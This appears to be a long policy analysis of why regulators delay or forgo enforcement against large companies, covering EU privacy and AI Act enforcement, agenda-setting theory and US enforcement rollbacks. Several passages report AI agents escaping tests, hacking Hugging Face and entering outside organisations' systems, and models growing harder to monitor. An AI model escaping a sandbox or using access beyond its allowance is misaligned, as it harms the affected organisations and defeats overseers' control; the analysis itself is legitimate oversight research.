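Four years of silence is fairly good evidence against the claim that the regulator was certain to act. But if the regulator ordinarily acts on one case in ten, even ten years of silence raises the odds of a secret deal, relative to ordinary inaction, by a factor of only about 1.1.

The assumption of a constant monthly chance is too simple. Investigators need time to gather evidence and hear the company's defense, so action in the first few months is probably rarer than the formula implies, and the chance of silence after six months is probably higher than 84%. The 84% also treats 24 months as a median, but the SEC's figure of about 24 months was an average, which a few very long cases can pull well above the median. With the same formula, an average of 24 months gives a median of about 17 months and a 78% chance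 of silence after six. But the SEC counted from the opening of an investigation, which an outsider may not know about.

Ordinary privacy complaints often move faster. The EDPB reports average times from complaint to closure that range from two months in Spain to 18 months in Romania, with 5.5 months in Ireland. These averages cover only closed complaints, so a complaint that has been open for four years does not affect them until the authority closes it.

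Campaigners' cases take much longer. noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023) reviewed more than 800 of its own cases and found that authorities had not decided 85.9% of them. More than 58% had been waiting for over 18 months, and only 3.9% had ended in a legal determination. If all the cases had been at least 18 months old, the 58% would imply a median of about 23 months on the formula above. Any newer cases would make the true median longer. Since noyb is a specialist group whose targets include some of the world's largest companies, its cases are a better guide to how regulators would handle a complaint against an AI developer than the average privacy complaint is.

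The Irish regulator took more than ten years to reach a first decision in the best-known case against a large technology company, which concerned Meta's transfers of European users' data to the United States. It fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023, after three rounds of litigation that Schrems had brought to make it handle the case. If the median wait is 24 months, a regulator that is certain to act has only about a 3% chance of taking ten years or longer. Either this case was a rare exception or the typical wait in cases of this size is much longer than 24 months.

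Small cases can be slow too. A decision on an illegal cookie banner can take three years in Austria, where the law allows six months, according to noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU*. In August 2021, noyb complained on behalf of an individual about the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, and the Belgian authority dismissed the complaint. The EDPB's *Binding Decision 1/2026* (2026) settled a dispute over the complaint between the Belgian and Austrian authorities. The EDPB overturned the dismissal in July 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* (2026), and the case had to go back to the Belgian authority almost five years after the complaint.

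### A handful of very large companies

Nobody has measured how often regulators act on credible reports against the largest AI developers, because there are too few companies and most of the laws are too new. Rates from other fields can still narrow the range of plausible estimates if the observer allows for the differences between fields.

The chance that a regulator eventually acts is probably well above 1.3%. An authority that oversees only a handful of developers can look at each of them, so OSHA's 191-year figure has no equivalent here. Violations by large companies may also be easier to find. Dyck and colleagues estimated that 47% of broadly defined securities fraud at large companies came to light, compared with 29% at smaller ones, probably because lawyers have more to gain from suing a large company. Ireland's four fines in 2025 suggest that regulators also reserve their biggest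 penalties for very large companies.

But large companies can afford to fight regulators for years. Luxembourg's privacy authority fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, and in March 2026 a court set the fine aside and sent the matter back to the authority, according to CMS. An observer should therefore expect action against an AI developer to be more likely than in an ordinary case, but slower.

Enforcement of new laws usually starts slowly. German authorities reported using their corrective powers in 1,431 decisions in 2019, the first full year of the GDPR, and in 3,261 in 2022. Part of the rise may reflect more complaints, but authorities also had to build up their staff and methods. If the European Commission took a median of 24 months to impose a formal sanction under the AI Act, there would be an 89% chance of no sanction in the first four months of its new powers, even if one were certain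 eventually. Milder steps can come much sooner, as the Commission's first information requests did.

With so few companies, a complete absence of sanctions is also less surprising than it looks. Suppose a regulator has credible reports against five developers and will eventually act on all of them, with a median delay of 24 months. If the cases are independent, there is a 42% chance that it will have acted on none of them after six months. In practice the chance is higher because the cases are not independent. The same few officials handle them under the same untested law, so one delay can hold up all five.

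These rates also come from real regulators, some of which industry may already influence, so they show how often regulators hold back, not how often an impartial regulator would. This probably matters little for most privacy complaints. Many concern small businesses or private individuals, such as someone whose security camera films the neighbors, and secret deals seem unlikely in more than a few of them. It matters more for the largest technology companies, where critics suspect industry influence. An observer who uses the Meta case to show that long delays are normal may be assuming that influence played no part in it, which is what she wants to test. The VRT complaint is a safer comparison because it took almost five years and was not against a technology giant.

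## How limited resources and unclear law produce inaction

An honest regulator with a fixed budget can have good reason to leave the strongest companies alone. It knows of more suspected violations than it can pursue, so it has to rank them. One sensible way is to score each case by what the public can expect to gain for the money:

score = chance of winning × value of winning ÷ cost

Suppose a case against a minor company costs one unit of budget, has a 90% chance of success, and would produce one unit of public benefit if it succeeded. A case against a leading AI developer would produce 40 units of benefit, but it costs 25 units of budget and has only a 40% chance of success. With 25 units to spend, the regulator can expect 22.5 units of benefit from 25 small cases (25 × 0.9) and only 16 from the large one (40 × 0.4). A regulator trying to maximize expected benefit would therefore put off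 the large case even if nobody had asked for leniency.

The developer can lower its own score because it can afford to openly contest every demand for documents and appeal every ruling, which raises the regulator's costs and reduces its chance of winning.

The numbers are invented, but varying them shows what would move the large case up the list.

| Case | Chance of winning | Value | Cost | Score |
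|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small case | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Large case | 0.4 | 40 | 25 | 0.64 |
| Large case after a court confirms that the law covers the conduct | 0.8 | 40 | 25 | 1.28 |
| Large case if outside experts do much of the work | 0.4 | 40 | 15 | 1.07 |
| Large case after a scandal raises the stakes | 0.4 | 60 | 25 | 0.96 |

The court ruling removes legal uncertainty, the outside experts ease a resource limit, and the scandal changes the agenda. Any one of them is enough to put the large case first.

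A bigger budget may not lead the regulator to take on the large case. If 40 small cases are waiting, a regulator with 30 units to spend brings 30 of them. With 45 units it brings all 40, which still yields more expected benefit than taking on the large one. The large case becomes worthwhile only at 48 units, because together with 23 small cases it yields an expected 36.7 units of benefit, against 36 from the 40 small ones. A regulator can therefore receive 50% more money and still not bring a case against the leading developer.

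The weakest part of the formula is the value it assigns to winning. If a victory over one leading developer made the others more careful, it might be worth 100 units instead of 40, and the score would rise to 1.6. The formula also leaves out the fact that a regulator that never sues large companies teaches them that violations have few consequences. An observer can fairly accuse a regulator of undervaluing large cases without suspecting it of a deal with the companies.

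### Relying on the companies for information

Large AI cases are expensive partly because the company knows far more about its models than the regulator does. The political scientist Nolan McCarty analyzed this problem in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2014), starting from the arguments over financial reform after the 2007 crisis. McCarty calls a field complex when officials find it hard to learn for themselves what a policy would do. They then depend on the industry for information, and often for trained staff. Companies can choose what to share, and officials cannot easily check it, so the more complex the field, the closer the results come to what the companies want, even without bribes or threats. One remedy McCarty favors is cultivating independent experts.

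The argument is theoretical, so it explains how dependence could weaken enforcement without measuring how often it does. It also blurs the line between resource limits and capture. When officials simply don't understand a model, the problem is a lack of skill. But if the company notices and withholds the facts they need, the industry is acting to turn regulation in its favor, which is part of the definition of capture.

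The European Commission's AI Office depends on AI companies for information about incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests. The Commission learned of both incidents from the companies, which briefed it privately before going public, according to Foo (2026). Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a later incident, known as RubyGems, although the office knew of it and was in contact with the company.

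Before August 2026, companies also largely decided whether regulators could access their models. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model with strong hacking abilities, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for Claude Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the AI Office would ensure it had access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began. Even with a right to inspect models, the office still needs people who know what to look for.

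### Why unclear law discourages a case

Legal doubt arises when no court has interpreted a law's wording. To win, a regulator must persuade a court that the law covers the conduct and prove what happened. It can estimate its chance of winning by multiplying the probabilities of doing each. In the large case above, a 50% chance that the law covers the conduct and an 80% chance of proving the facts give a 40% chance of winning.

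The AI Act is unclear in several places. It requires companies to report "serious incidents" but does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be, which may be why RubyGems produced no formal report. The scope of its exemption for research and testing is also unclear. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), published a year before the Hugging Face attack, examined how far the research exemptions go.

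A case can also set a bad precedent. If a court rules that the law does not cover the conduct, the regulator loses this case and probably every similar one. Suppose such a ruling would do 20 units of harm, and the large case has a 50% chance of producing one. The large case's score then falls from 0.64 to (0.4 × 40 − 0.5 × 20) / 25 = 0.24. If the harm were more than 32 units, the score would be negative, and the regulator should not bring the case even if somebody else paid for it.

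This gives a regulator reason to wait. It may hold off until it has published guidance, so the company can't argue that it had no fair warning. It may also wait for better facts, such as a breach by a model that the company was already selling, where the research exemption would hardly matter. If the chance that the law covers the conduct rose from 50% to 90% and nothing else changed, the chance of winning would be 72% and the score would be (0.72 × 40 − 0.1 × 20) / 25 = 1.07, which is higher than the small case's score. Someone who sees only the first, less clear-cut incident will see a regulator doing nothing.

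*Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms* is a recent example of an enforcement case that failed in court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, sued the company, then called Facebook, in December 2020. It argued that Facebook had illegally kept a monopoly by buying two potential rivals, Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first complaint in 2021 because the FTC had not supported its claim about the company's market share, then let an amended one go ahead. After a trial in spring 2025, he ruled for Meta that November.

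The outcome depended on which companies Meta competed with. The FTC defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left Snapchat and a small network called MeWe as Meta's only rivals. Boasberg found that people now used Facebook and Instagram largely to watch videos, as they did on TikTok and YouTube, and that Meta had no monopoly once he counted those two as rivals. He also held that the FTC had to prove Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, not just in the past. The agency had spent almost five years on the case, and it appealed in January 2026.

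The loss shows the risks of both suing on a contestable theory and waiting to sue. The FTC reviewed both purchases when Facebook made them and did not try to block either. TikTok did not exist in its present form then, so the facts were worse for the agency by the time of the trial.

One loss is also weak evidence of the average risk of losing. The FTC closed its investigation of Google's search business in 2013 without suing, but the US Justice Department won its case over Google's search monopoly in August 2024. Agencies sometimes bring large cases under doubtful law, so legal uncertainty makes inaction more likely but not inevitable.

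### The AI Office's first four months

Reports of the AI Office's size differ mostly because they count different teams. Stan (2026) reports 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A Commission official told Soares that the whole office had 145 staff, with 34 in the compliance team and 38 in the safety team. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen gave the European Parliament similar figures of more than 140 and over 40, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

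The Commission also wanted 38 more people. McNeil described them as a new team about to start work, but Soares reports that the posts were only a proposal and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. They are easy to confuse with the 38 people already in the safety team.

The EU AI Office has had trouble filling posts for reasons that have little to do with any one company. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in 2025, found that the office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading labs could earn seven figures. Staff had to be EU citizens, the Commission wanted a balance of nationalities, and hiring took months, so some candidates took other jobs while they waited. The UK's AI Security Institute could pay above normal civil service rates and recruit from nearly any country, and it had about 250 staff by August 2025. At least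 two people had moved there from the AI Office that year.

Several critics thought the office was too small for its job. A cross-party group of members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in May 2026 to say so, according to Captain Compliance's *EU AI Act Enforcement Powers Activate*. The campaign group Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

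Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, dates the first information requests to 24 August, and other reports fit that date. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that Virkkunen had said the Commission used its new powers for the first time that week. That was three days before the confirmation Huxiu reported, so the office looked idle for even less time than Huxiu's account implies. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) puts the confirmation at a press briefing on 1 September. The later dates probably refer to further public statements about the same letters.

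Virkkunen said that the office had asked developers how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, also had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Borak (2026) notes in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the US, Europe and Asia.

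The copyright letters resemble the small cases in the ranking. An official can check from a desk whether a company has published a summary, but needs experts and access to judge whether it properly assessed the risk of an agent breaking out. If the office's first fine is for missing paperwork, that would be weak evidence that the office was protecting anyone from enforcement over safety.

Virkkunen also said that the requests had not gone to every developer because the office had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. The Commission had openly spent the previous year on what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", so this contact need not be a sign of a private understanding. Later events also fit badly with a promise to OpenAI or Anthropic.

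In October, the Commission formally demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Uuk reports that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, a question on which the companies hold most of the evidence.

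On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The legal doubt is serious because both incidents happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". A Commission official replied, in effect, that the office would not police testing itself, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could also count as a failure of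 risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's lawyers may be right, but no court has tested either argument.

Campaigners wanted the office to move faster. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that wrote to the Commission before August, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Touzet also wanted the office to concentrate its few enforcement staff on the developers of the most capable models, which implies that the large cases are worth much more than 40 units. The November open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes, also asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their computing power and test results. That would reduce the dependence McCarty describes.

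The Commission's record under an earlier law suggests that its pace on AI is normal. The Digital Services Act's rules for very large online platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X that December. It imposed no fines in the first year, as Christoph notes, and fined X €120 million in December 2025. Christoph adds that the team behind those cases was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition law. If the AI Office opens proceedings in December or January, it will have taken about as long, with fewer people and a harder legal question.

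The AI Office is a better example of slow enforcement than of non-enforcement. Resource limits and legal uncertainty explain the slowness well, but a hidden agreement does not, because the Commission has sent the two companies repeated formal demands and publicly argued for a broad reading of its powers over them.

### What each explanation should leave behind

Resource limits and legal uncertainty should leave different traces, and some of them are visible from outside.

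| Explanation | Traces to expect | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource limits | Delays for weak and strong companies alike; vacancies; repeated requests for money; cheap cases before expensive ones; more action some time after new staff arrive | The regulator turns down money or staff, or delays one company's case while pursuing equally expensive ones |
| Legal uncertainty | Cases that stick to the clear parts of the law; new guidance or requests to amend the law; written legal advice; hesitation by other regulators under the same wording; quick action after a favorable ruling | The regulator has already won on the same point, or has done nothing for years to clarify it |

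Evidence about other companies is the most useful, because a real staff shortage would rarely delay only one company's case. An observer should therefore compare similar companies that the same officials handle under the same law. The AI Office's letters to more than 30 companies are a start, because they will show whether it treats similar replies the same way.

The legal traces take longer to appear, particularly under new laws. California's SB 53, the AI safety law behind the complaint against OpenAI, had been in force for only weeks at the time of the complaint, so nobody could yet compare how the state had applied it to other companies.

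Changes over time can also help test these explanations. Suppose the EU funds the 38 posts and the office fills them in 2027. If resources were the main obstacle, the office should be doing visibly more by 2028, perhaps by evaluating models itself. If it has the staff, wins a ruling that the Act covers escaped agents, and still does nothing about a clear breach, limited resources and unclear law both become much less likely explanations. The observer would still have to allow for the delay before new staff become useful, and for the possibility that the extra money went to smaller cases.

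### Who kept the budget small and the law vague

Industry lobbying may have caused both the small budget and the vague clause, and researchers can partly test this. For a budget, they can compare what the regulator requested with what it received, check who lobbied the people who cut it, and look at agencies under the same government whose industries lobby less. For a vague clause, they can compare successive drafts with the industry's position papers. A good case to check is the 2026 AI Act revision, where the AI Office's duty to open proceedings became optional between drafts. If a company's paper asked for that change before it appeared, lobbying becomes a more likely explanation.

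Even a close match would not settle the matter, because legislators might have made the same change anyway. Regulators often want discretion for the same reasons that companies want them to have it. Lobbyists also work on both sides, and a vague phrase can be the only one that opposing groups would accept. Some vagueness comes from a lack of foresight. Scannell told Euronews that the AI Act "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing" with agents that escape during tests.

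The AI Office's pay scales and citizenship rules apply across the Commission, so AI companies are very unlikely to have caused them. It is less clear whether companies influenced the office's budget. Transformer puts it at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million the UK's institute started with, even though the institute has no law to enforce. Industry pressure could explain part of that gap, but so could the EU's budget negotiations or a British decision to spend heavily on AI safety.

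EU lawmakers agreed on the research exemption in 2024, two years before the Hugging Face attack, so the exemption can't have been part of a deal about that attack. Evidence that companies lobbied for it would make regulatory capture a more probable explanation and legal uncertainty a less probable one. Such evidence would support a hidden agreement much less, because a company has less need to lobby for a weaker law if the regulator has secretly promised not to apply the current one.

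## How agenda choices keep cases from being brought

A shortage of staff or a doubtful clause stops cases that somebody has thought about bringing. Some cases never get that far because nobody in a position to act has asked whether the regulator should bring them. Others are not brought because a president or minister has told officials, often openly, to work on something else. Both are agenda choices, but they leave different evidence.

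### How an issue reaches officials

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of how issues come to a government's attention in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In the late 1970s, he conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government who worked on health and transport, and asked which subjects were taking up their time. He concluded that problems, policies and politics develop largely independently.

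Officials often don't treat a bad condition as a problem until a statistic, a disaster or a complaint persuades them that they should act. Specialists draft and argue over policy proposals for years, often before anyone else wants them. Politics includes elections, changes of administration, the national mood and pressure from organized groups. An issue has its best chance when a recognized problem, a proposal and favorable politics come together. Kingdon called this moment a policy window, and it usually passes quickly. He also found that the president and senior appointees had the most influence over which subjects the government took up, while specialists had more influence over the options.

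Kingdon studied new laws and programs, but enforcement seems to work in a similar way. In the summer of 2026, the Hugging Face break-in presented the EU's AI Office with a problem, and the office could respond with powers it gained on 2 August. By October, the Commission had sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. If the break-in had happened a year earlier, the office would have lacked those powers. By contrast, when a developer quietly skips part of a risk assessment, there is no victim or press coverage, and officials may never discuss it. An observer should therefore read less into silence about an obscure breach than into silence about a notorious one, which officials can hardly have overlooked.

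### Power that keeps an issue from coming up

Sometimes an issue stays off the agenda because that suits somebody powerful. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this argument in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), which criticized political scientists such as Robert Dahl, who had studied power in New Haven by looking at who got their way in actual disputes. Bachrach and Baratz argued that power also works by limiting public debate to questions that are harmless to the powerful, so a researcher who studies only disputes will miss this kind of power.

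*Power and Poverty* (1970) defines a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge, open or latent, to the decision-maker's interests. The means range from violence and threats to dismissing a demand as unpatriotic or sending it to a committee that never reports. The hardest kind to detect involves no act at all. People with a grievance stay quiet because they expect to lose or to suffer for raising it.

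An official might decide not to open a file on an AI developer because she expects the company would respond by canceling a planned data center. There would then be no letter, meeting or draft complaint for anyone to find, and the company might never learn of her decision.

### Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson tried to study this kind of inaction systematically in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). He compared Gary and East Chicago, neighboring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago passed a pollution control ordinance in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962.

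Crenson's explanation was the structure of local industry. East Chicago had several steel companies, none of them dominant, while US Steel had founded Gary and the city's prosperity depended on it. For years, hardly anyone in Gary raised the subject of dirty air, apparently because people assumed that the company would object and win. When activists did raise it, the company neither fought nor helped them. One activist complained that its executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing, and thought that an open fight might have achieved more. The issue finally made progress largely because the state or federal government threatened to step in. Even then, Crenson argued, US Steel influenced the content of the ordinance without taking any action on it.

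Matthew Crenson found little sign of overt pressure in Gary, Indiana, so he attributed the city's delay in regulating air pollution to U.S. Steel's reputation for power. To check whether the pattern held beyond Gary, he also used interviews with local leaders in 51 American cities. Where leaders regarded industry as powerful, air pollution was less likely to have become a political issue, even after he controlled for pollution levels.

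Raymond Wolfinger and Nelson Polsby, two political scientists who defended Dahl's approach, doubted that anyone could do this kind of research properly. Every event has endless alternatives that never occurred, and somebody has to choose which of them matter. Polsby answered that the significant ones are outcomes that a good number of residents wanted and did not get. If residents pursued those outcomes openly, ordinary research would find them. An outsider who decides that a city should have debated pollution substitutes his own priorities for the residents'. People in Gary, for example, may have cared more about jobs. Wolfinger added in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971) that researchers would struggle to tell a person who stays silent out of fear from one who is content or has not thought about the matter.

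Comparing cities answers much of this. East Chicago had already passed an air pollution ordinance in similar conditions, so Crenson had a real alternative to compare with Gary. Steven Lukes, who praised the study in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), added that it is reasonable to assume people would rather not be poisoned, at least if cleaner air doesn't have to mean losing their jobs.

The comparison does not prove that the company's reputation caused the delay. Gary also had a strong party organization, which East Chicago lacked when it passed its ordinance, and a city that depends on one employer has honest reasons to be cautious. The evidence from 51 cities helps, but it relies on local leaders' beliefs, and some of them may have called industry powerful because nobody had challenged it.

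If Crenson was right, a company can be the reason for a government's inaction without doing anything. The Gary case is best classed as an agenda choice, even though US Steel was the reason for it. It was not a hidden agreement, since nobody communicated or promised anything, and it falls outside Carpenter's definition of capture, which requires the industry to act. For AI, the equivalent test would compare governments that have similar powers over the same developer but depend on it to different degrees. If only the more dependent governments stay silent after the same incident, their resources and laws are less likely to fully explain the silence.

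### Open political direction in the United States

Agenda choices are easier to study when politicians announce them. On 3 February 2025, two weeks after President Trump returned to office, the new leadership of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau froze all of its investigations and cases. A week later, Trump ordered a pause of at least 180 days in enforcing the law against bribing foreign officials. By early March, federal agencies had halted or tried to drop cases against at least 89 companies, about a quarter of those that the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen was tracking, according to Michigan Public (2025). In April, the Justice Department told prosecutors to close cryptocurrency investigations that did not fit its new policy.

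Public Citizen's *Deleting Tech Enforcement*, published that August, found that the administration had inherited 142 federal investigations and enforcement actions against technology companies. Agencies had withdrawn 38 of them and halted nine, a total of 47, or one in three. Cryptocurrency companies accounted for 23 of the 47.

Public Citizen's January 2026 update, *Canceled Corporate Enforcement*, covers companies of all kinds and lists 145 canceled and 14 frozen actions against a total of 166 companies. Bloomberg Law's *White-Collar Enforcement Sinks Under Trump, Group Says* (2026) gives 162 canceled actions from the same report, so the exact number of canceled actions is uncertain. By October 2026, the number of companies with canceled cases had grown from 153 to 205, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants*.

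The tracker relies on public records and news reports and is incomplete. Public Citizen also acknowledges that an investigation does not prove a violation, and that another administration might not have pursued every case. Still, a government that drops a third of its inherited cases against one sector in six months has changed its priorities.

### Did donors do better?

Public Citizen argues that companies bought this leniency. Of the 166 companies in its January update, 55 had ties to the administration, and 31 of those (19% of the total) had donated to Trump's inauguration or his White House ballroom. A report from Senator Murphy's office, with a foreword by Public Citizen's research director, found that one-fifth of 122 favored companies had donated to the inauguration.

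These percentages mean little without the donation rate among companies whose cases continued. If that rate were also 19%, an observer could not use donations to infer which companies got off. Large companies give to most inaugurations and also attract most of the big cases. The other totals lack the same comparison. Common Dreams reported in April 2025 that agencies had dropped or paused cases against at least 17 inaugural donors, and that companies facing federal cases had given a total of $50 million. Public Citizen's *Corporations Benefiting From Enforcement Rollback Funnelled $200M+ to Trump-Aligned SuperPAC* puts the favored companies' gifts to a Trump-aligned super PAC at $210.5 million.

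Public Citizen's August report allows a rough comparison. Four of its tables list companies' known ties whether or not the administration dropped, froze or softened their cases. The table below counts the companies whose entries mention a donation to the inauguration by the company, its chief executive or another company involved in the case.

| Kind of case | Donors among companies with an eased case | Donors among the other companies |
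|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 9 of 21 | 0 of 6 |
| Financial technology | 3 of 11 | 0 of 6 |
| AI | 1 of 3 | 1 of 9 |
| Antitrust | 3 of 4 | 4 of 7 |
| All (PayPal counted once) | 15 of 38 (39%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |

The administration eased cases against 15 of the 20 donors (75%) and 23 of the 46 other companies (50%). But much of the gap comes from which agency had the case. The CFPB eased 11 of its 12 cases against financial technology companies, including eight of the nine that involved no donor, while the FTC and the Justice Department eased none of their six.

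The antitrust row fits the donor theory least well. Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple's chief executive each gave $1 million, yet all four companies still faced their antitrust cases in August 2025. Mark Zuckerberg visited the White House several times and offered $450 million to settle the case against Meta. According to Public Citizen, the heads of the two antitrust agencies met Trump in the Oval Office and persuaded him to let the trial go ahead. Meta did not get its settlement, and the FTC lost the case in court that November. The meeting is still troubling because it suggests that the president could have stopped the case.

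### Dropped by category or company by company

A government that changes its priorities would likely drop a whole category of cases, including those against companies without political connections. If it were doing one company a private favor, it would likely still pursue others accused of the same thing.

The cryptocurrency cases mostly fit the first pattern. The SEC closed its investigations of generous donors, but also those of Horizen Labs and Immutable, for which Public Citizen lists no ties. Most of the cases that survived were of a different kind. For example, SafeMoon and Unicoin faced fraud allegations, and Gryphon Digital Mining faced questions about a pandemic loan.

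SEC lawyers kept up their work on more traditional kinds of fraud while the agency retreated on crypto, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Fraud Enforcers Keep Pace Under Trump Despite Crypto Retreat*. A staff shortage would probably have affected those fraud cases too.

*The S.E.C. Was Tough on Crypto* (New York Times, 2025) makes a more careful comparison. According to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Times reporters reviewed more than 10,000 SEC announcements and hundreds of court records from three administrations. They found that the SEC had pulled back in 61% of the 23 crypto cases it inherited. *SEC Dropped 60% of Crypto Cases After Trump Returned to Office* reports a figure of 4% for other cases, but that counts only dismissals. The SEC dismissed seven of the 23 crypto cases, or 30%, which is still more than seven times the rate for other cases.

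The newspaper also looked at the cases that continued. The Daily Beast confirms that five of the seven dismissed cases involved parties with known ties to the administration. AllMind, an automated news summary, reports such ties in three of the seven frozen or settled cases and none of the nine active ones. If ties had made no difference, the chance that all eight connected cases would be among the 14 dismissed, frozen or settled would be about 0.6%.

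That is much stronger evidence than the donor percentages, but it doesn't show why the connected companies did better. Big exchanges are more likely than small operators accused of fraud to have lobbyists and to face disputes about registration. A proper test would compare companies of similar size facing similar charges. Studies of earlier administrations could do this because they had far larger samples, but it is hard to do with 23 cases. Some ties also formed after the decision. The founder of Cumberland DRW bought $100 million of shares in Trump's media company the month after the SEC dropped its case. The purchase could have been a reward, or the founder may simply have thought the shares were a good investment.

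The Times found no evidence of direct pressure from Trump. The SEC says that many crypto tokens are not securities and that it was wrong to make policy by suing companies. CoinMarketCap's *SEC Admits Certain Past Crypto Enforcement Helped No Investors* reports that the agency later said some of its past crypto cases had misread the law. The SEC had argued the opposite in court until its leadership changed, so its new legal view was at least partly an agenda choice rather than a result of legal uncertainty. Christopher Martin, a senior SEC lawyer who retired after the agency dropped a case he had led, called it "a complete surrender." Securities Docket's *The NYT's Deep Dive on the SEC's Pivot Away from Crypto Cases* notes that crypto companies welcomed what the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has called a "new day" for their industry. If the previous administration was unusually harsh on crypto,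 the number of cases it left behind is a poor benchmark for what a neutral regulator would do.

A few outcomes do look specific to one company. The SEC had accused Justin Sun's Tron companies of fraud. Sun spent $193.6 million on Trump's crypto ventures, and the SEC joined him in asking a court to pause the case. The SEC later charged Unicoin with fraud, and Public Citizen lists no ties for that company. Differences in the allegations may justify the different treatment, but a general change of view about registration does not explain why a fraud case stopped. Fat Brands, a restaurant company, had given $100,000 to the inauguration. Trump fired the prosecutor leading a criminal case against it, according to news reports that Public Citizen cites, and the Justice Department later moved to dismiss the charges. These two cases deserve more weight than a long list of donors, because the usual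 explanations fit them less well.

Leniency toward a whole industry can still be improper. Crypto companies, led by Coinbase and Ripple, funded a super PAC that spent more than $130 million, and Trump's family has its own crypto businesses. An industry that can change policy for everyone in it doesn't need to negotiate case by case. Regulatory capture is therefore a strong explanation for the retreat from crypto enforcement, and a secret deal with any one company is less necessary to explain it.

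### What this means for AI companies

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House recommended that the FTC review the investigations it had inherited from the previous administration to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation." FTC and SEC investigations of OpenAI were still open when Public Citizen published its August count, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration.

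The published plan makes the FTC likely to close cases against AI developers, with or without a private understanding. If the agency quietly closes one, that is therefore very weak evidence of a hidden agreement rather than an agenda choice. It would be more suspicious if the agency closed one developer's case and pursued a competitor for the same conduct.

By August 2025, agencies had eased cases against three of the 12 AI companies that Public Citizen lists, but all three cases were part of one Labor Department inquiry into how the data-labeling company Scale AI treated its workers. On 1 May 2025, the department announced that it would stop enforcing a rule on classifying workers as contractors, and eight days later it closed the inquiry. Scale AI had donated $125,000, and one of its former executives was a White House adviser. The inquiry also covered Scale AI's partners Upwork and HireArt,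 which had no listed ties. The rule change is enough to explain the closure, though a favor to Scale AI would also have ended the inquiry for its partners.

An agency that openly announces its enforcement policy does not always give reasons for each case. The CFPB dismissed or rolled back 42 public enforcement actions in eight months, typically without explanation, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Trump's CFPB Has Let More Than 40 Lawbreakers Off the Hook* (2025). The bureau's retreat from enforcement was widely known, but outsiders could not tell whether a particular dismissal followed the general policy or a private request.

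### The EU's postponement is a change of law

The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules is a different kind of event from these American cases, though it is sometimes grouped with them. The rules concern AI that companies use for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit decisions, or build into regulated products such as toys. They were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, arguing that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The European Parliament and the member states then agreed to postpone the rules until December 2027 for the sensitive uses and August 2028 for the products.

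Until then, a company that ignores those rules breaks no duty that a regulator could enforce, so even an EU official who disliked the delay could not bring a high-risk case in 2026. The American bribery law, by contrast, remained in force throughout Trump's pause, and prosecutors held back from using it. Another president could resume enforcement by signing an order, and prosecutors could still charge conduct from the period of the pause if the time limit had not run out.

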